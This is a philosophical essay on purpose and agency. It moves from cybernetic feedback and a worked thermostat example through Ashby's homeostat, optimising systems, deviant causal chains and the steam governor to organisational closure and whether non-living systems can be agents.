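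Rosenblueth and colleagues also applied the idea to voluntary action. A man who decides to drink selects a purpose, not a sequence of muscle contractions. In some patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull, the hand carrying a glass to the mouth swings more and more widely until the water spills. Badly adjusted feedback has the same effect. If each correction is two and a half times the error, an error of 2 becomes −3 and then 4.5. Rosenblueth and colleagues therefore suggested that the cerebellum controls the feedback in purposeful movement.

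### A heater

Suppose that a room loses 0.1 degrees an hour for each degree by which it is warmer than the air outside. A controller adds 0.9 degrees an hour for each degree by which the room is below 20. If $T$ is the temperature of the room and $E$ the temperature outside, then below 20 degrees

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 0.9(20 - T) - 0.1(T - E).$$

The room's temperature stops changing when the two terms are equal, which happens at $T = 18 + 0.1E$. When it is 0 degrees outside, the room stays at 18, because the controller adds $0.9 \times 2 = 1.8$ degrees an hour and the room loses $0.1 \times 18 = 1.8$.

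Now the temperature outside falls to −10. The room starts to lose 2.8 degrees an hour while gaining only 1.8, so after six minutes it is at about 17.9. The controller then adds 1.89 degrees an hour and the loss is 2.79, so six minutes later the room is at about 17.81. It settles at 17, where it gains and loses 2.7 degrees an hour. Without feedback, the heating would have stayed at 1.8 and the room would have cooled to 8, a fall of ten degrees instead of one.

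Yin, in *Restoring Purpose in Behavior*, argues that causation running in one direction, from earlier events to later behaviour, does not apply to systems with negative feedback. But causation in the heater does run in one direction. The temperature at noon affects the heating just after noon, which affects the temperature at six minutes past. Although the heater's parts form a loop, no later event affects an earlier one. *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation* makes a similar point about a man looking for his car keys, who is guided by his past experience and not by the future event of finding them.

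Rosenblueth and colleagues declined to discuss causation and said that purpose, as they defined it, was independent of causation. A naturalist needs to explain how goals can make a causal difference, and the heater is an example. If someone turns the dial from 20 to 21 when it is 0 degrees outside, the room settles at 18.9 degrees instead of 18. The dial setting is a present physical state, and changing it changes the temperature at which the room settles, so in this sense a goal can be an ordinary difference-maker.

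### Missing goals and too many goals

Taylor (1950), in *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness*, attacked almost every part of the 1943 paper. He pointed out, for example, that under its definition a motionless object shows "behaviour" whenever other things move around it. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior* that he seemed to object to nearly everything in their paper.

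His most damaging objection, which Israel Scheffler developed at the end of the 1950s, was that a goal may be absent or impossible to reach. Alchemists looked for the philosopher's stone, and a cat may wait for hours at a mousehole with no mouse in it. The alchemists and the cat have purposes, but they cannot receive signals from a stone that does not exist or a mouse that is not there.

The heater suggests an answer. Its controller compares the measured temperature with a stored value of 20 degrees, so it can work even though the room never reaches 20 degrees and nothing at that temperature sends it a signal. Engineers call the stored value a *reference signal*, and *Living Control Systems* (Powers, 1989) made it central to a theory of human behaviour. Yin likewise holds that organisms control what they perceive. On this view, the cat stays at the hole, whether or not there is a mouse, because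 what it sees does not yet match an internal reference.

This seems a good reply, but it changes the theory. The goal is now an internal state rather than an external object, so we can no longer identify it from inputs and outputs. We also have to explain what makes the cat's reference state about mice. Feedback does not explain this, so someone who accepts the reply still needs an account of content such as Dretske's or Millikan's.

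Scheffler's other objection was that the same behaviour can fit many goals. Someone who had seen the heater only on days when it was 0 outside might think that its goal was 18 degrees. A cold day would correct this, but there are subtler rivals. The controller's rule can be multiplied out:

$$0.9(20 - T) = 18 - 0.9T.$$

The right-hand side describes a device that supplies 18 degrees an hour, less 0.9 for each degree of warmth in the room. It predicts the same heating but includes no target. We can't decide between these descriptions from behaviour alone, as expected from the theorem about deterministic policies. Examining the controller's mechanism can help. If one part stores the number 20, and changing that part alone moves the resting temperature, then the description with a target corresponds to something in the mechanism.

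### The ball in the bowl

A ball released on the side of a bowl rolls down, rocks back and forth and comes to rest at the bottom. If someone pushes it, it returns. Hardly anyone would say that the ball is trying to get to the bottom, so a theory of purpose should explain how the ball differs from the heater.

The equations of motion don't do this. With the heating off, the room cools at a rate of $0.1(T - E)$, so its temperature approaches the temperature outside much as the ball approaches the bottom of the bowl. With the heating on, the room's equation simplifies to

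$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -\bigl(T - (18 + 0.1E)\bigr),$$

which has the same form. The room cools or warms in proportion to its distance from a resting point, whether or not it has a controller.

The 1943 classification excludes the ball at the first step because whoever lifted the ball supplied the energy for its descent. But it also counts a soaring bird as passive, since the air supplies the bird's energy. A vulture gliding down to a carcass has a goal if anything does, so the source of the energy does not seem to determine whether behaviour is goal-directed.

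R. B. Braithwaite proposed in 1947 that the mark of goal-directed behaviour is *plasticity*, the ability to reach the same goal by different routes in different circumstances. Kodaj still builds a definition of teleology on this idea in *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology*. Gerd Sommerhoff and Ernest Nagel paired plasticity with *persistence*. Babcock and McShea (2023), in *Goal Directedness and the Field Concept*, describe plasticity as finding a path to the goal from many starting points, and persistence as getting back onto the path after a disturbance. The heater and the ball each have both properties.

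Nagel therefore added that the compensating variables must be independent, meaning that the state of one must not determine the state of the other by a law of nature. When it gets colder outside, the heater burns more fuel, but no law of nature connects cold weather with burning fuel. In the ball's case, the disturbance is a displacement and the compensation is the pull back towards the bottom, and the size of the displacement determines the strength of the pull.

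A critic can object that Nagel's condition separates the ball from the heater only if we treat the heater's wiring as variable and the bowl's shape as fixed, and Nagel would have to justify that. The ball's position determines the pull only for a bowl of a given shape, since any position can go with any pull if the shape can vary. If we hold the heater's wiring fixed, the temperature at the thermometer determines the heating just as strictly.

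I think we can draw his distinction better by looking for a separate link that carries information about the system's state. If we hold a lit match near the thermometer while the room is at 18 degrees, the heating goes off and the room cools, because the reading no longer matches the room's temperature. We have interfered only with the signal. We can't do this with the ball. A magnet under the bowl could stop it from reaching the bottom, but only by adding another force, since no part of the ball carries information about where it is.

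A separate link of this kind shows that a thing is under control, which requires much less than having beliefs. Bennett denies that thermostats believe anything, and he would say the same of the heater. He would also say it of a chameleon catching a fly if one simple mechanism connected the fly's position with the movement of the tongue. In his view, the more mechanisms a creature uses to pursue one goal, the better the case for saying that it has beliefs and desires.

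### Ashby's homeostat

If someone rewired the heater to cool the room, feedback would move the temperature further from the target. At 18 degrees, with 0 outside, the room would lose 1.8 degrees an hour through the walls and another 1.8 to the cooler, which would run harder as the room got colder.

In 1948 the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could recover from changes like this. His *homeostat* had four connected units, each with a pivoted magnet. The position of each magnet depended on currents from all four units and controlled the current that its own unit sent out. If a magnet swung too far from the centre, a switch in its unit moved to another of 25 settings, which changed how the unit responded to the currents. Ashby had chosen the settings with random numbers, and the four switches together had $25^4 = 390{,}625$ combinations. The switches kept moving until they reached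 a combination that held all four magnets near the centre. When an experimenter reversed a connection, the magnets swung away, the switches moved again, and the machine usually found another stable arrangement.

We could add such a switch to the heater, so that whenever the room is below 15 degrees, the switch reverses the connection between thermometer and heater at random intervals. If the heater were miswired, the room would get cold, but the switch would eventually restore the right connection and leave it in place once the room had warmed up. The heater would then adapt to a change in the effects of its own output, which is what Kenton and colleagues look for in an agent. The ball fails this test because it will not return to its resting point after someone turns the bowl upside down.

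The homeostat's search is blind, however, because it does not use its past to choose the next setting. A ball on a shaking tray with hollows of different depths will also keep moving until it falls into one deep enough to hold it, so changing state until reaching a stable one is not enough for purpose. The homeostat adds a second loop, which changes the rule by which the first one works.

### Flint's optimising systems

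In *The ground of optimization*, Alex Flint defines an *optimising system* as one that tends to move from a wide range of starting configurations to a much smaller set of target configurations, even if something disturbs it on the way. His definition covers the whole system, so it applies to a room, its heater and the weather together. It excludes billiard balls in motion, because moving one changes where they all stop, and a satellite, because it stays in a new orbit after a push.

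Flint accepts that a ball in a valley is an optimising system, but a weak one. The system can recover from changes in the ball's position and speed, but from little else. If we add a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom, the system can also overcome a barrier across the slope, because the robot lifts the ball over it. The heated room falls somewhere between these two systems.

It isn't clear how to count the disturbances a system can withstand. The cold weather moved the room's resting point from 18 to 17. The heater withstood the weather if the target is anything from 16 to 19, but not if it is exactly 18. The target configuration also differs from the goal in the controller, because the room's temperature goes to 18 or 17 while the controller compares it with 20. *Defining optimization* says there is still no accepted formal definition of an optimising system.

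*Retargetability*, one of Flint's three ways of comparing systems, seems more useful here than the definition. A system is retargetable if a very small change to it would make it optimise for something else. Changing a few memory cells will send the robot to a different place, and turning the dial slightly will change the temperature at which the room settles. To make the ball settle elsewhere, someone has to reshape the valley. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would mean altering the DNA in all its cells. People are highly retargetable. A man about to turn on a light will leave it off if someone whispers to him that a baby is asleep.

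Flint doubts that we can generally say which part of a system does the optimising. A man cannot earn money without a liver, but it would be odd to call his liver an optimiser. It would be just as odd to ask whether the planet or the star is doing the orbiting. The warning is fair, but we can still find a part, such as the dial, that determines what the rest of the system will bring about.

### Guidance from outside

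Daniel McShea argues that a goal-directed thing is guided from outside, by a large surrounding structure that he calls a *field*. A sea turtle finds the beach where it hatched by following the Earth's magnetic field, and a dung beetle rolls its ball in a straight line away from the dung heap using the light of the Milky Way. Beetles lost their way when experimenters fitted them with shields that hid the sky. Babcock and McShea argue that fields explain persistence and plasticity, because the field is present wherever the animal starts or strays. They accept that a ball in a bowl is also goal-directed, though only minimally.

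Babcock and McShea (2021), in *An externalist teleology*, say that the theory frees biology from the mysterious inner natures that Aristotle ascribed to living things. For Aristotle, a hammer gets its purpose from the person who made it, while an oak has a source of change in itself. Babcock and McShea think that all goal-directed things, like the hammer, get their direction from an external source.

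The theory is right that an animal cannot steer without something to steer by. But Babcock and McShea also claim that the magnetic field is the turtle's only source of information about the way to its beach, and this seems wrong. Two turtles from different beaches can meet in the same place and the same field, then swim off in different directions, so something inside them must differ. Similarly, the air in a room affects the thermometer but does not determine whether the controller's target is 20 or 21. Babcock and McShea could reply that the person who set the dial had an intention, since they also count intentions as fields. But after that person has left the house, it is the dial, an ordinary physical device, that affects the heating.

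A person chose the heater's setting. Ferreira (2026), in *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*, notes that feedback explains how a system keeps to a target, but not which of several possible targets becomes active. Some philosophers think living things differ from heaters because they have targets of their own. For instance, Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness*, base goals on how an organism maintains itself.

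### The climber who lets go

Feedback may also help with a problem that Davidson left open. In his 1973 paper "Freedom to Act", he imagined a climber holding another man on a rope. The climber wants to be rid of the weight and the danger, and he knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his grip loosens and the other man falls. His desire and belief gave him a reason to loosen his grip and caused it to loosen, but he did not let go intentionally. Philosophers call such cases *deviant causal chains*. Davidson despaired of saying how a reason must cause a movement for the movement to be an action.

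Harry Frankfurt argued in 1978 that causal theories are mistaken because they focus only on what came before a movement. He thought the important question is whether the person guides the movement while it is happening. A person can guide a movement without doing anything. A driver coasting downhill may be happy with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls, but he is guiding the car if he is ready and able to step in.

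This fits the climber well. If his glove had frozen to the rope, a man who was dropping his partner on purpose would shake his hand free, whereas the unnerved man's fingers would go slack. If the partner found a ledge and took his own weight, the man acting on purpose would no longer have a reason to let go and might stop, but the unnerved man's hand would go on trembling.

Feedback adds a mechanism to Frankfurt's description. To be ready to step in, a person needs something that registers how the movement is going, compares this with how it should go, and corrects the difference. Neuroscientists can look for such a feedback loop. A loop that guides a movement is also one of its causes, so guidance does not compete with causation, as Frankfurt's wording might suggest it does.

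Speed is one of three difficulties for feedback accounts. Karl Lashley pointed out in 1951 that a pianist's fingers can move too fast for signals from one stroke to control the next. The pianist still plays each note intentionally, so guidance can't always mean correction during the movement. Perhaps guidance requires only that she can correct the passage as a whole, or that earlier feedback trained her fingers.

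The second difficulty is that a loop can guide a movement without the person guiding it. A feedback mechanism widens a man's pupils in the dark, but he does not widen them. Frankfurt saw this and required that the guidance come from the person and not merely from some mechanism within him, though he did not explain what makes the difference. The heater example suggests that a movement is the man's own action if his desire or intention sets the reference with which the loop compares it. None of his desires or intentions sets the reference for his pupils.

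But a desire could also set a reference by a freak route. Suppose the climber's horror at his own wish disturbs a reflex in his hand, so that the reflex's target becomes an open hand and it forces his fingers apart against any resistance. His desire has set the reference, and feedback guides the movement, but he still does not let go on purpose. The deviance now lies in how the desire set the reference. Feedback therefore rules out the ordinary version of the case but does not define action. A naturalist can accept this, since none of the conditions that seem to be missing is a reason to think that the causes of action are not physical.

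### The steam-engine governor

If feedback loops can produce purposeful behaviour, we may not need beliefs to explain it. In 1995 the philosopher Tim van Gelder argued that much of cognition may work like the governor that James Watt fitted to steam engines. The engine turns a vertical spindle with two hinged arms, each with a heavy ball at the end. When the engine speeds up, the arms swing outwards and partly close the steam valve, which slows the engine down. When it slows, the arms drop and the valve opens.

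Van Gelder contrasted this with a governor that a programmer might design. It would measure the engine's speed, compare it with the desired speed, calculate a change to the valve, make the change and start again. Watt's governor has no such steps. If $\theta$ is the angle of the arms from the vertical, its behaviour follows from a single equation,

$$\frac{d^2\theta}{dt^2} = (n\omega)^2 \cos\theta \sin\theta - \frac{g}{l}\sin\theta - r\frac{d\theta}{dt},$$

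where $\omega$ is the speed of the engine, $n$ depends on the gears, $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity, $l$ is the length of the arms and $r$ depends on friction. A second equation describes how the engine's speed depends on the valve, and so on $\theta$.

Van Gelder denied that the angle of the governor's arms represents the speed. The angle matches the speed only when both are steady. Arms 30 centimetres long settle at about 34 degrees if the spindle turns 60 times a minute, and at about 47 degrees if it turns 66 times. If the speed jumps from 60 to 66, the arms are still near 34 degrees for a moment. The arms and the engine also affect each other all the time, and he thought "representation" was too simple a word for a relation that the equations describe exactly.

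William Bechtel replied that the angle does represent the speed, because it stands in for the speed in controlling the valve. The speed affects the valve only through the angle. Bechtel seems to be right. The delay shows only that the angle can be briefly wrong, and a thermometer also takes time to respond. If someone lifted the arms by hand, the engine would slow down as though it had been running too fast, just as a match near the thermometer turns off the heating. One variable can carry information about another even when a single equation describes the whole process.

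It doesn't follow that the governor has beliefs, or that it would be a good model of a creature that did. Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio pointed out that the engine's speed acts on the governor at every moment, so the governor never has to deal with anything absent. They called a problem "representation-hungry" if solving it depends on things that are distant, merely possible or non-existent, or on features shared by physically very different things. Planning next year's holiday and waiting for a mouse that isn't there are both such problems. We can learn little from the governor's success about how anyone solves problems of this kind.

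Even if van Gelder is right that the best description of a brain is a set of equations with no separate steps of measuring and calculating, beliefs would not be unnecessary, because a belief could be a coarse-grained pattern in the process the equations describe. Suppose the bulb has burned out and a man walks to a shop to buy another. For most of the way he can't see or hear the shop, so no signal from it corrects his course. But if a neighbour tells him it has closed down, he turns round, and an explanation of why has to mention some state in him that concerned the shop and that the neighbour's words changed.

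## Self-maintaining systems and goals of their own

Rosenblueth and colleagues count a torpedo that steers towards a ship as purposeful because feedback corrects its course. In the early 1950s the philosopher Hans Jonas objected that the purpose is not the torpedo's own. *Naturalized Teleology* (Sachs 2022) sets out his argument. If a human pilot steers the torpedo, the purpose is hers and the torpedo is her instrument. If an automatic regulator then replaces her, Jonas thought, the regulator has no purpose because it is just another mechanical part, and it makes no sense for the torpedo as a whole suddenly to acquire one.

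This argument overlooks that a whole can have features its parts lack, as a naturalist has to say about people and their neurons. Jonas had a better point about need. An animal that finds no food will starve, whereas nothing goes well or badly for a torpedo. He said living things have a "needful freedom", meaning that they are partly independent of their surroundings but must keep drawing on them to stay alive. He doubted that science could describe this. He thought that an observer who knew all of physics but had no body would see only atoms that had come together for a while, and that we recognise organisms because we are alive ourselves.

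Sachs accepts the complaint about feedback but not the doubt about science, and defends the organisational approach. On this approach, a system has goals of its own when its activity helps to keep it in existence. The system's activity can then be judged a success or failure by what the system needs to continue, without a designer having to supply a standard.

### Constraints that rebuild one another

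In the 1970s the biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela introduced the term *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for "self-making". An autopoietic system is a network of processes that produces its own components, and these components keep the network going and separate it from its surroundings. A living cell is the standard example. Its parts soon break down after it bursts, whereas the parts of a dismantled computer last for years.

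Montévil and Mossio (2015), in *Biological organisation as closure of constraints*, object that this idea does not specify what forms the circle. Circular processes, such as the water cycle, are common in lifeless nature too. Montévil and Mossio propose that in living things the circle consists of constraints.

A *constraint* affects how a process goes but stays the same while the process lasts. A sloping board is a constraint on a ball that rolls down it. The board is an external constraint because the rolling does nothing to make or repair it. A system has *organisational closure* when each of its constraints depends on at least one other and helps to maintain at least one other. This closure applies only to the constraints. Energy and matter still flow through the system, and it would fall apart without them.

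In a cell, some enzymes speed up the reactions that make fatty molecules for the membrane. An enzyme comes out of each reaction unchanged, so over a few seconds it is a constraint. Over hours or days it breaks down, and the cell has to build another. The membrane is also a constraint, because it keeps the raw materials close enough together to react, but it loses molecules and needs repair. The cell needs an intact membrane to replace its enzymes and working enzymes to repair its membrane.

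A simplified calculation shows what this dependence means. Suppose that a cell loses a tenth of its membrane and a tenth of its enzymes every hour, and that each makes it possible to replace the other. If $m$ and $e$ are the present amounts, as percentages of normal, then an hour later they are

$$m' = 0.9m + 0.1e, \qquad e' = 0.9e + 0.1m.$$

In a healthy cell, the membrane and the enzymes both stay at 100. If a poison stops the enzymes from repairing the membrane but does them no other harm, then $m' = 0.9m$, and after ten hours the membrane is down to about 35. The enzymes are also down, to about 74, because a failing membrane supports fewer new ones. In the heater, by contrast, a broken thermometer lets the room get cold but doesn't make the dial deteriorate.

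Jonas's bodiless observer could find organisational closure by working out which structures channel which processes, how long each structure lasts, and what replaces it. These are all physical facts, so an observer doesn't have to be alive to tell an organism from a passing collection of atoms.

Closure is also the basis of a theory of biological functions. Mossio, Saborido and Moreno (2009), in *An Organizational Account of Biological Functions*, define functions as causal relations subject to closure in living systems. The heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping helps to maintain the body, which maintains the heart. Swampman's heart would therefore have a function from its first beat, whereas on Millikan's theory it would have none because Swampman lacks the right ancestors. Sachs adds that natural selection cannot be the source of purpose, since it operates only on organisms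 that already maintain themselves.

Millikan could answer that she wants to know which effect of a heart is its function, not how organisms arose. Her theory also handles malformed hearts more easily. A heart that has never pumped contributes nothing to the body that maintains it, so a defender of closure needs some other reason to say that it is supposed to pump. That reason might be that the rest of the body is organised in a way that requires a pump.

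### Why a flame is supposed to fall short

Defenders of the organisational approach classify flames, hurricanes and Bénard cells as self-organising but not self-determining. A candle flame seems to maintain itself, since its heat melts the wax that climbs the wick and fuels it. Bénard cells are the regular patterns of flow that form in a thin layer of liquid heated from below. These patterns guide the movement of the molecules in them but have no influence on the source of heat. A living cell, by contrast, repairs its membrane, takes in food and removes its waste, and so maintains some of the conditions on which it depends.

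Cells and flames both produce only some of the conditions they need. A cell does not make its own sugar supply or sunlight, and a flame helps to prepare its next drop of fuel. A clearer difference is that a cell contains many constraints that rebuild one another. A candle flame has its own heat and shape, but a candle-maker supplies the wick and wax. This difference in organisation is real, though it looks like one of degree. Sachs admits that it isn't entirely clear why adding more constraints should turn self-organisation into self-determination.

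In *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, Mossio and Bich (2017) treat self-organising physical systems as a controversial case. They also concede that a symbiosis or an ecosystem might realise closure and so have goals. If an ecosystem such as a pond can have goals in this sense, we cannot define an agent by closure alone.

### Three conditions for agency

Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, ask for more than self-maintenance. They start from the thought that an agent does something by itself, according to some goal or norm, in an environment. This gives them three conditions:

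- *Individuality*: the system itself, and not an observer, distinguishes the system from its surroundings.
- *Interactional asymmetry*: the system is an active source of what happens between it and its surroundings.
- *Normativity*: the system regulates this activity according to norms of its own.

Their argument for the individuality condition is a regress. A desk, a lamp and a pen form a "workplace" only because someone finds it useful to group them. If every agent's boundary depended on an observer in this way, each observer would need another observer, without end. They think that most robots are individuals only because an observer groups their parts or because screws hold those parts together. The regress shows that some agents must have boundaries that don't depend on an observer, but not that they must make those boundaries themselves, since a pebble has an edge without an observer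 or any activity. The better reason for including self-production is that it picks out one boundary as important to the system's own survival, which a Markov blanket does not.

Interactional asymmetry is hard to define. One proposal is that an agent supplies the energy for its actions, as a cell does when it pumps ions through its membrane. But this would exclude a gliding bird, as Rosenblueth and colleagues' classification did, even though the bird steers with slight movements of its wings. Another proposal is to look for statistical evidence that changes inside the system come before changes outside it. Barandiaran and colleagues point out that the usual measures rely on assumptions, such as stable statistics and nearly linear effects, that may not hold for living things. A Parkinson's patient's tremor begins inside the patient and uses the patient's energy, but it isn't an action. The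 normativity condition seems to exclude it, because the patient does not regulate the tremor by any standard.

According to Ohmura and colleagues, Simon McGregor complained in 2016 that the three conditions describe how agents appear to us and are hard to state mathematically. He recommended ascribing agency from outside, through the intentional stance. His complaint is fair, since "doing something by itself" is close to what we wanted to define. But his alternative excludes too little, because he later proved that every deterministic policy fits some belief and goal. Someone might reasonably accept vaguer conditions that exclude more.

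López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, try to make the organisational approach testable. They separate four things that people often run together:

- *autonomy*, when a system regenerates the constraints it depends on;
- *goal-directedness*, when its organisation steers it towards conditions in which it can survive;
- *agency*, when structures that it maintains itself lead it to act in light of what may happen, before it happens;
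- *open-endedness*, when it can change what it senses, what it controls and what counts as success.

A thermostat lacks autonomy because someone else made and maintains its sensor, and it lacks agency because it can only correct errors within a scheme that someone else set. A virus cannot rebuild its constraints without a host, though it can take part in agent-like processes inside one.

One of their proposed measures, the Semantic Closure Index, concerns "interpreters", the parts that connect a signal with a response. Each interpreter $i$ gets a weight $W_i$ for how much it matters to survival. We then ask whether the system itself maintains the part ($c_i = 1$ if so, otherwise 0) and whether disturbing the part disrupts the response ($f_i = 1$ or 0). The index is

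$$\text{SCI} = \frac{\sum_i W_i\, c_i\, f_i}{\sum_i W_i}.$$

Suppose an engineered cell relies equally on three working receptors. It makes two of them, and the experimenters keep supplying the third, so the cell scores ⅔. If it made all three, it would score 1.

Calculating this index requires first deciding where the system ends, because $c_i$ depends on what counts as inside. López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that closure is always a hypothesis about a particular system at a particular timescale. They propose to test it by listing the constraints and what maintains them, disabling one, and checking whether the system restores it without help. They also propose repeating the analysis with other plausible boundaries. This answers part of McGregor's complaint, because it specifies what evidence would count against a claim of closure. It doesn't provide a formula for agency, and López-Díaz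 and Gershenson say that no single measure would be enough.

### A cell that steers by its metabolism

Many bacteria swim in straight runs, interrupted by tumbles that point them in a new direction. They reach food by tumbling less often when conditions are improving. Since the 1960s, most biologists had assumed that a bacterium controls its tumbling with receptors for particular chemicals, regardless of the state of its metabolism. In 2010 Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo published a computer model of a cell without separate receptors. The cell has a very simple metabolism that uses outside resources to make more of the cell's own chemicals, and the state of this metabolism determines how often the cell tumbles.

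The simulated cells swam to the resources their metabolism needed. Because a substance can affect a cell's swimming only by affecting its metabolism, the cell is not attracted to something that resembles food but that it cannot use. Blocking the reaction that uses a certain food also removes the attraction to that food. Biologists have observed similar patterns in some real bacteria.

The model shows that a system can steer by how well it is maintaining itself, without a designer's list of what is good for it, which is roughly what the normativity condition requires. But the programmers chose how the metabolism affects the tumbling. If they had reversed the connection, the cell would have swum away from its food. A real cell with the reversed connection would probably have died before it could divide, so natural selection explains why the bacteria we find have the useful one. Closure may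 explain why food is good for a bacterium, but we still need something like Millikan's history to explain why the bacterium goes towards it.

### The disappearing agent

When Davidson's man flips a switch, his desire and belief cause his finger to move. Some philosophers complain that this leaves nothing for the man to do. Thomas Nagel wrote in 1986 that if we view the world from outside, everything anyone does is part of a course of events that "no one 'does' but that happens". In 1992 David Velleman described the problem as finding an agent "at work amid the workings of the mind". He thought the usual explanation by desires and beliefs was adequate only for people who are in some way alienated from what they do, such as an addict who injects heroin while wishing she could resist. To explain full agency, he added another mental state that plays the agent's role.

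Hornsby replies in *Agency and Alienation* that such a state is "too little too late". It is too little because whole human beings act, not states inside them, and too late because the person was already involved in whatever led up to the action. In her example, Jane gets a complete account of the nerve impulses that occur when someone raises an arm, but the account never mentions an organism. Jane would understand how an arm comes to go up, but not what it is for someone to raise it.

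Hornsby's own account is that a woman raises her arm intentionally if she tries to raise it, thereby exercises her capacity to raise it, and the arm goes up because she tries. This excludes a case in which a neuroscientist intervenes between the attempt and the movement, since the arm then goes up without her exercising that capacity. Hornsby admits that the account is circular and doesn't mean it as an analysis.

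Jane's puzzlement is weaker evidence than Hornsby supposes. Someone who read a second-by-second list of the positions of 22 people and a ball might not realise that one team had won a football match. It wouldn't follow that the victory was something beyond those movements and the rules of the game. Similarly, Jane may lack the right description of the events she knows about. Hornsby is right that an agent is a human being and not a part of one, but a naturalist can agree. The man flips the switch by being in states that move his finger, just as Gus hurts Lilian by stepping on her toe.

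That still leaves Frankfurt's problem of why the man moves his finger but does not widen his own pupils. In 2022, Henry Potter and Kevin Mitchell argued that the cause of an action is the organism as a whole, which needn't be mysterious if the organism is sufficiently integrated. As Ohmura and colleagues explain it, the parts of such a system are so closely connected that it makes no sense to consider them separately, because what matters is how they are related. On this view, a wish differs from a pupil reflex because it is sensitive to much of what the man knows, remembers and cares about. The suggestion is plausible, though integration must come in degrees, and some things that people do on purpose, such as scratching an itch, involve very little of it.

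### Another cause, or another description

Ohmura and colleagues object that integration cannot give a whole any causal power beyond that of its interacting parts. Some defenders of closure disagree. In *Emergence, Closure and Inter-level Causation in Biological Systems*, Mossio, Bich and Moreno (2013) argue that the relations among a configuration's constituents give it irreducible properties, and that these properties give it distinctive causal powers. They call closure an emergent causal regime.

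The effects of a bacterium depend on how its molecules are arranged as well as on which molecules it has. If someone puts bacteria through a blender, most of the molecules survive, but the bacteria can no longer swim. But the arrangement is part of the physical state. A full description of where every molecule was, how it was moving and how it was interacting with the others would include it. If the arrangement determined something that this complete state left open, the completeness of the physical would be false, and we would need evidence from cells to believe that. Blending bacteria doesn't provide that evidence, because it changes their physical state along with their organisation.

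Potter and Mitchell also appeal to indeterminacy at the lowest level, which would leave the organism room to settle what happens. But the organism's physical state still fixes the chances of each outcome, so the organism could contribute something beyond that state only by changing those chances. The same reply applies to using quantum mechanics to make room for souls.

The organism is therefore probably not an additional cause, but it may still be the right cause to mention. A bacterium keeps swimming while it replaces its molecules, but stops if its organisation breaks down. The swimming depends on that organisation and usually not on the identity of a particular molecule, so the organisation is proportional to the effect in Yablo's sense. López-Díaz and Gershenson similarly say that agency adds no immaterial force or vital principle to the mechanisms in a cell, only a condition on how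 the system produces and maintains those mechanisms.

In *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, Barandiaran (2025) makes the bolder claim that autonomous systems ground a special form of causality in which actions replace events, norms replace laws and goals replace equilibria. This is hard to accept literally, because a bacterium's swimming is still an event and its molecules still obey the laws of physics. It is more credible as a claim about explanation. We learn more from being told that the bacterium is heading for food than that its molecules are obeying those laws, which they would also do if the cell were destroyed.

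### Goals that do not help anyone survive

A worker honeybee usually dies if she stings a mammal, because the sting tears out of her body. She also rarely has any offspring. If a system's own goals are whatever helps keep it in existence, defending the hive does not seem to be one of hers. Mossio and Bich's concession about systems larger than a single organism suggests the reply that the colony maintains itself and stinging serves the colony. But then the bee serves the colony's goal as a torpedo serves the navy's, and Jonas's complaint about the torpedo applies to her too.

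A human suicide pilot is a more difficult case. Jonas denied that a torpedo has a purpose of its own, yet a man who steers the same torpedo into a ship certainly has one, and he knows that achieving it will kill him. People also risk their lives when they go on hunger strike, smoke, or give up safe jobs to climb mountains.

A defender of closure can answer that self-maintenance makes something an agent but need not be the aim of everything it does. The pilot could not want to sink the ship unless his body had been keeping itself alive for years. This reply keeps the claim that agents are self-maintaining systems but gives up the claim that self-maintenance determines their goals, since nothing about the pilot's metabolism explains why he wants to sink this ship and not another.

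The same difficulty arises for harmless goals. When Davidson's man turns on the light to read a novel, it makes no difference to his survival. Barandiaran and others therefore extend the idea from metabolism to behaviour. They hold that a pattern of sensing and moving can maintain itself. For example, a habit of reading in the evening maintains itself if each evening's reading makes the next more likely. The pattern would then have its own conditions for continuing, which could differ from what the body needs.

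This explains how someone can have a stake in something that doesn't keep them alive. But it makes goals of one's own too easy to acquire. Heroin use also maintains itself, yet the addict in Velleman's example regards it as opposed to her real goals, and her wish to stop may be much weaker as a habit. The account also doesn't explain one-off goals, such as turning on the light because a neighbour has asked for it tonight. These require beliefs and desires with particular contents, and closure doesn't explain how a brain state comes to be about a light.

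### Whether agency needs living matter

If agency requires organisational closure, almost no present machine is an agent. A robot that returns to its charger keeps itself working, so it is closer to an organism than a torpedo is. But it doesn't rebuild its motors or circuits, and they don't depend on it to do so. People supply its parts, repairs and tasks. López-Díaz and Gershenson make this point about ordinary machines in general, but insist that it is due to how we build them, not what they are made of. They call closure "substrate-neutral", so a synthetic system that wasn't alive could be an agent if it regenerated its own constraints, had conditions of survival, and anticipated what would affect them.

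Barandiaran and colleagues say that the organisation they describe is not restricted to living organisms. Tomczyk, in *I Act Therefore I Live?*, notes that their three conditions for agency do not mention being alive, and uses their approach to argue that groups of people, and people combined with machines, can be autonomous agents. Mossio and Bich, however, think it highly unlikely that anything outside biology realises closure.

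These positions are compatible if one side is talking about what is possible and the other about what exists. The dispute is about *precariousness*, the condition of something that would fall apart if it did not keep rebuilding itself. Jonas thought that only precarious things could have needs, and so only they could have purposes. A system of metal parts could be precarious if the parts wore out quickly and the system had to keep replacing them. A computer simulation of a cell is not precarious, because when the metabolism in the chemotaxis model fails, certain numbers in the computer's memory go to zero but the memory is unharmed. On this view, copying the pattern of a cell's states isn't enough to produce purposes, because the organisation that matters includes physically making and repairing the parts.

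Precariousness explains well why an organism has needs, but it is less clear that having goals requires having needs. Suppose the man's body stopped wearing out, so that he no longer had to eat, breathe or replace cells, but his brain worked as before. His organisation would no longer be closed, because none of his parts would depend on the others to rebuild them. He could still want light to read by, believe that the switch works the lamp, and get up to change the bulb if the lamp didn't come on. If he still has goals, then goals depend on how his states guide what he does. Closure may then explain how the first agents came to exist, but not be part of what makes him an agent.

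A defender of precariousness can reply that the man keeps his goals only because he was once an ordinary living man, and that something built without needs would never have acquired any. This reply makes agency depend on history, as Dretske and Millikan make content depend on it. It would also allow a machine to inherit goals from the people who built or trained it, which is close to what Jonas denied about the torpedo.

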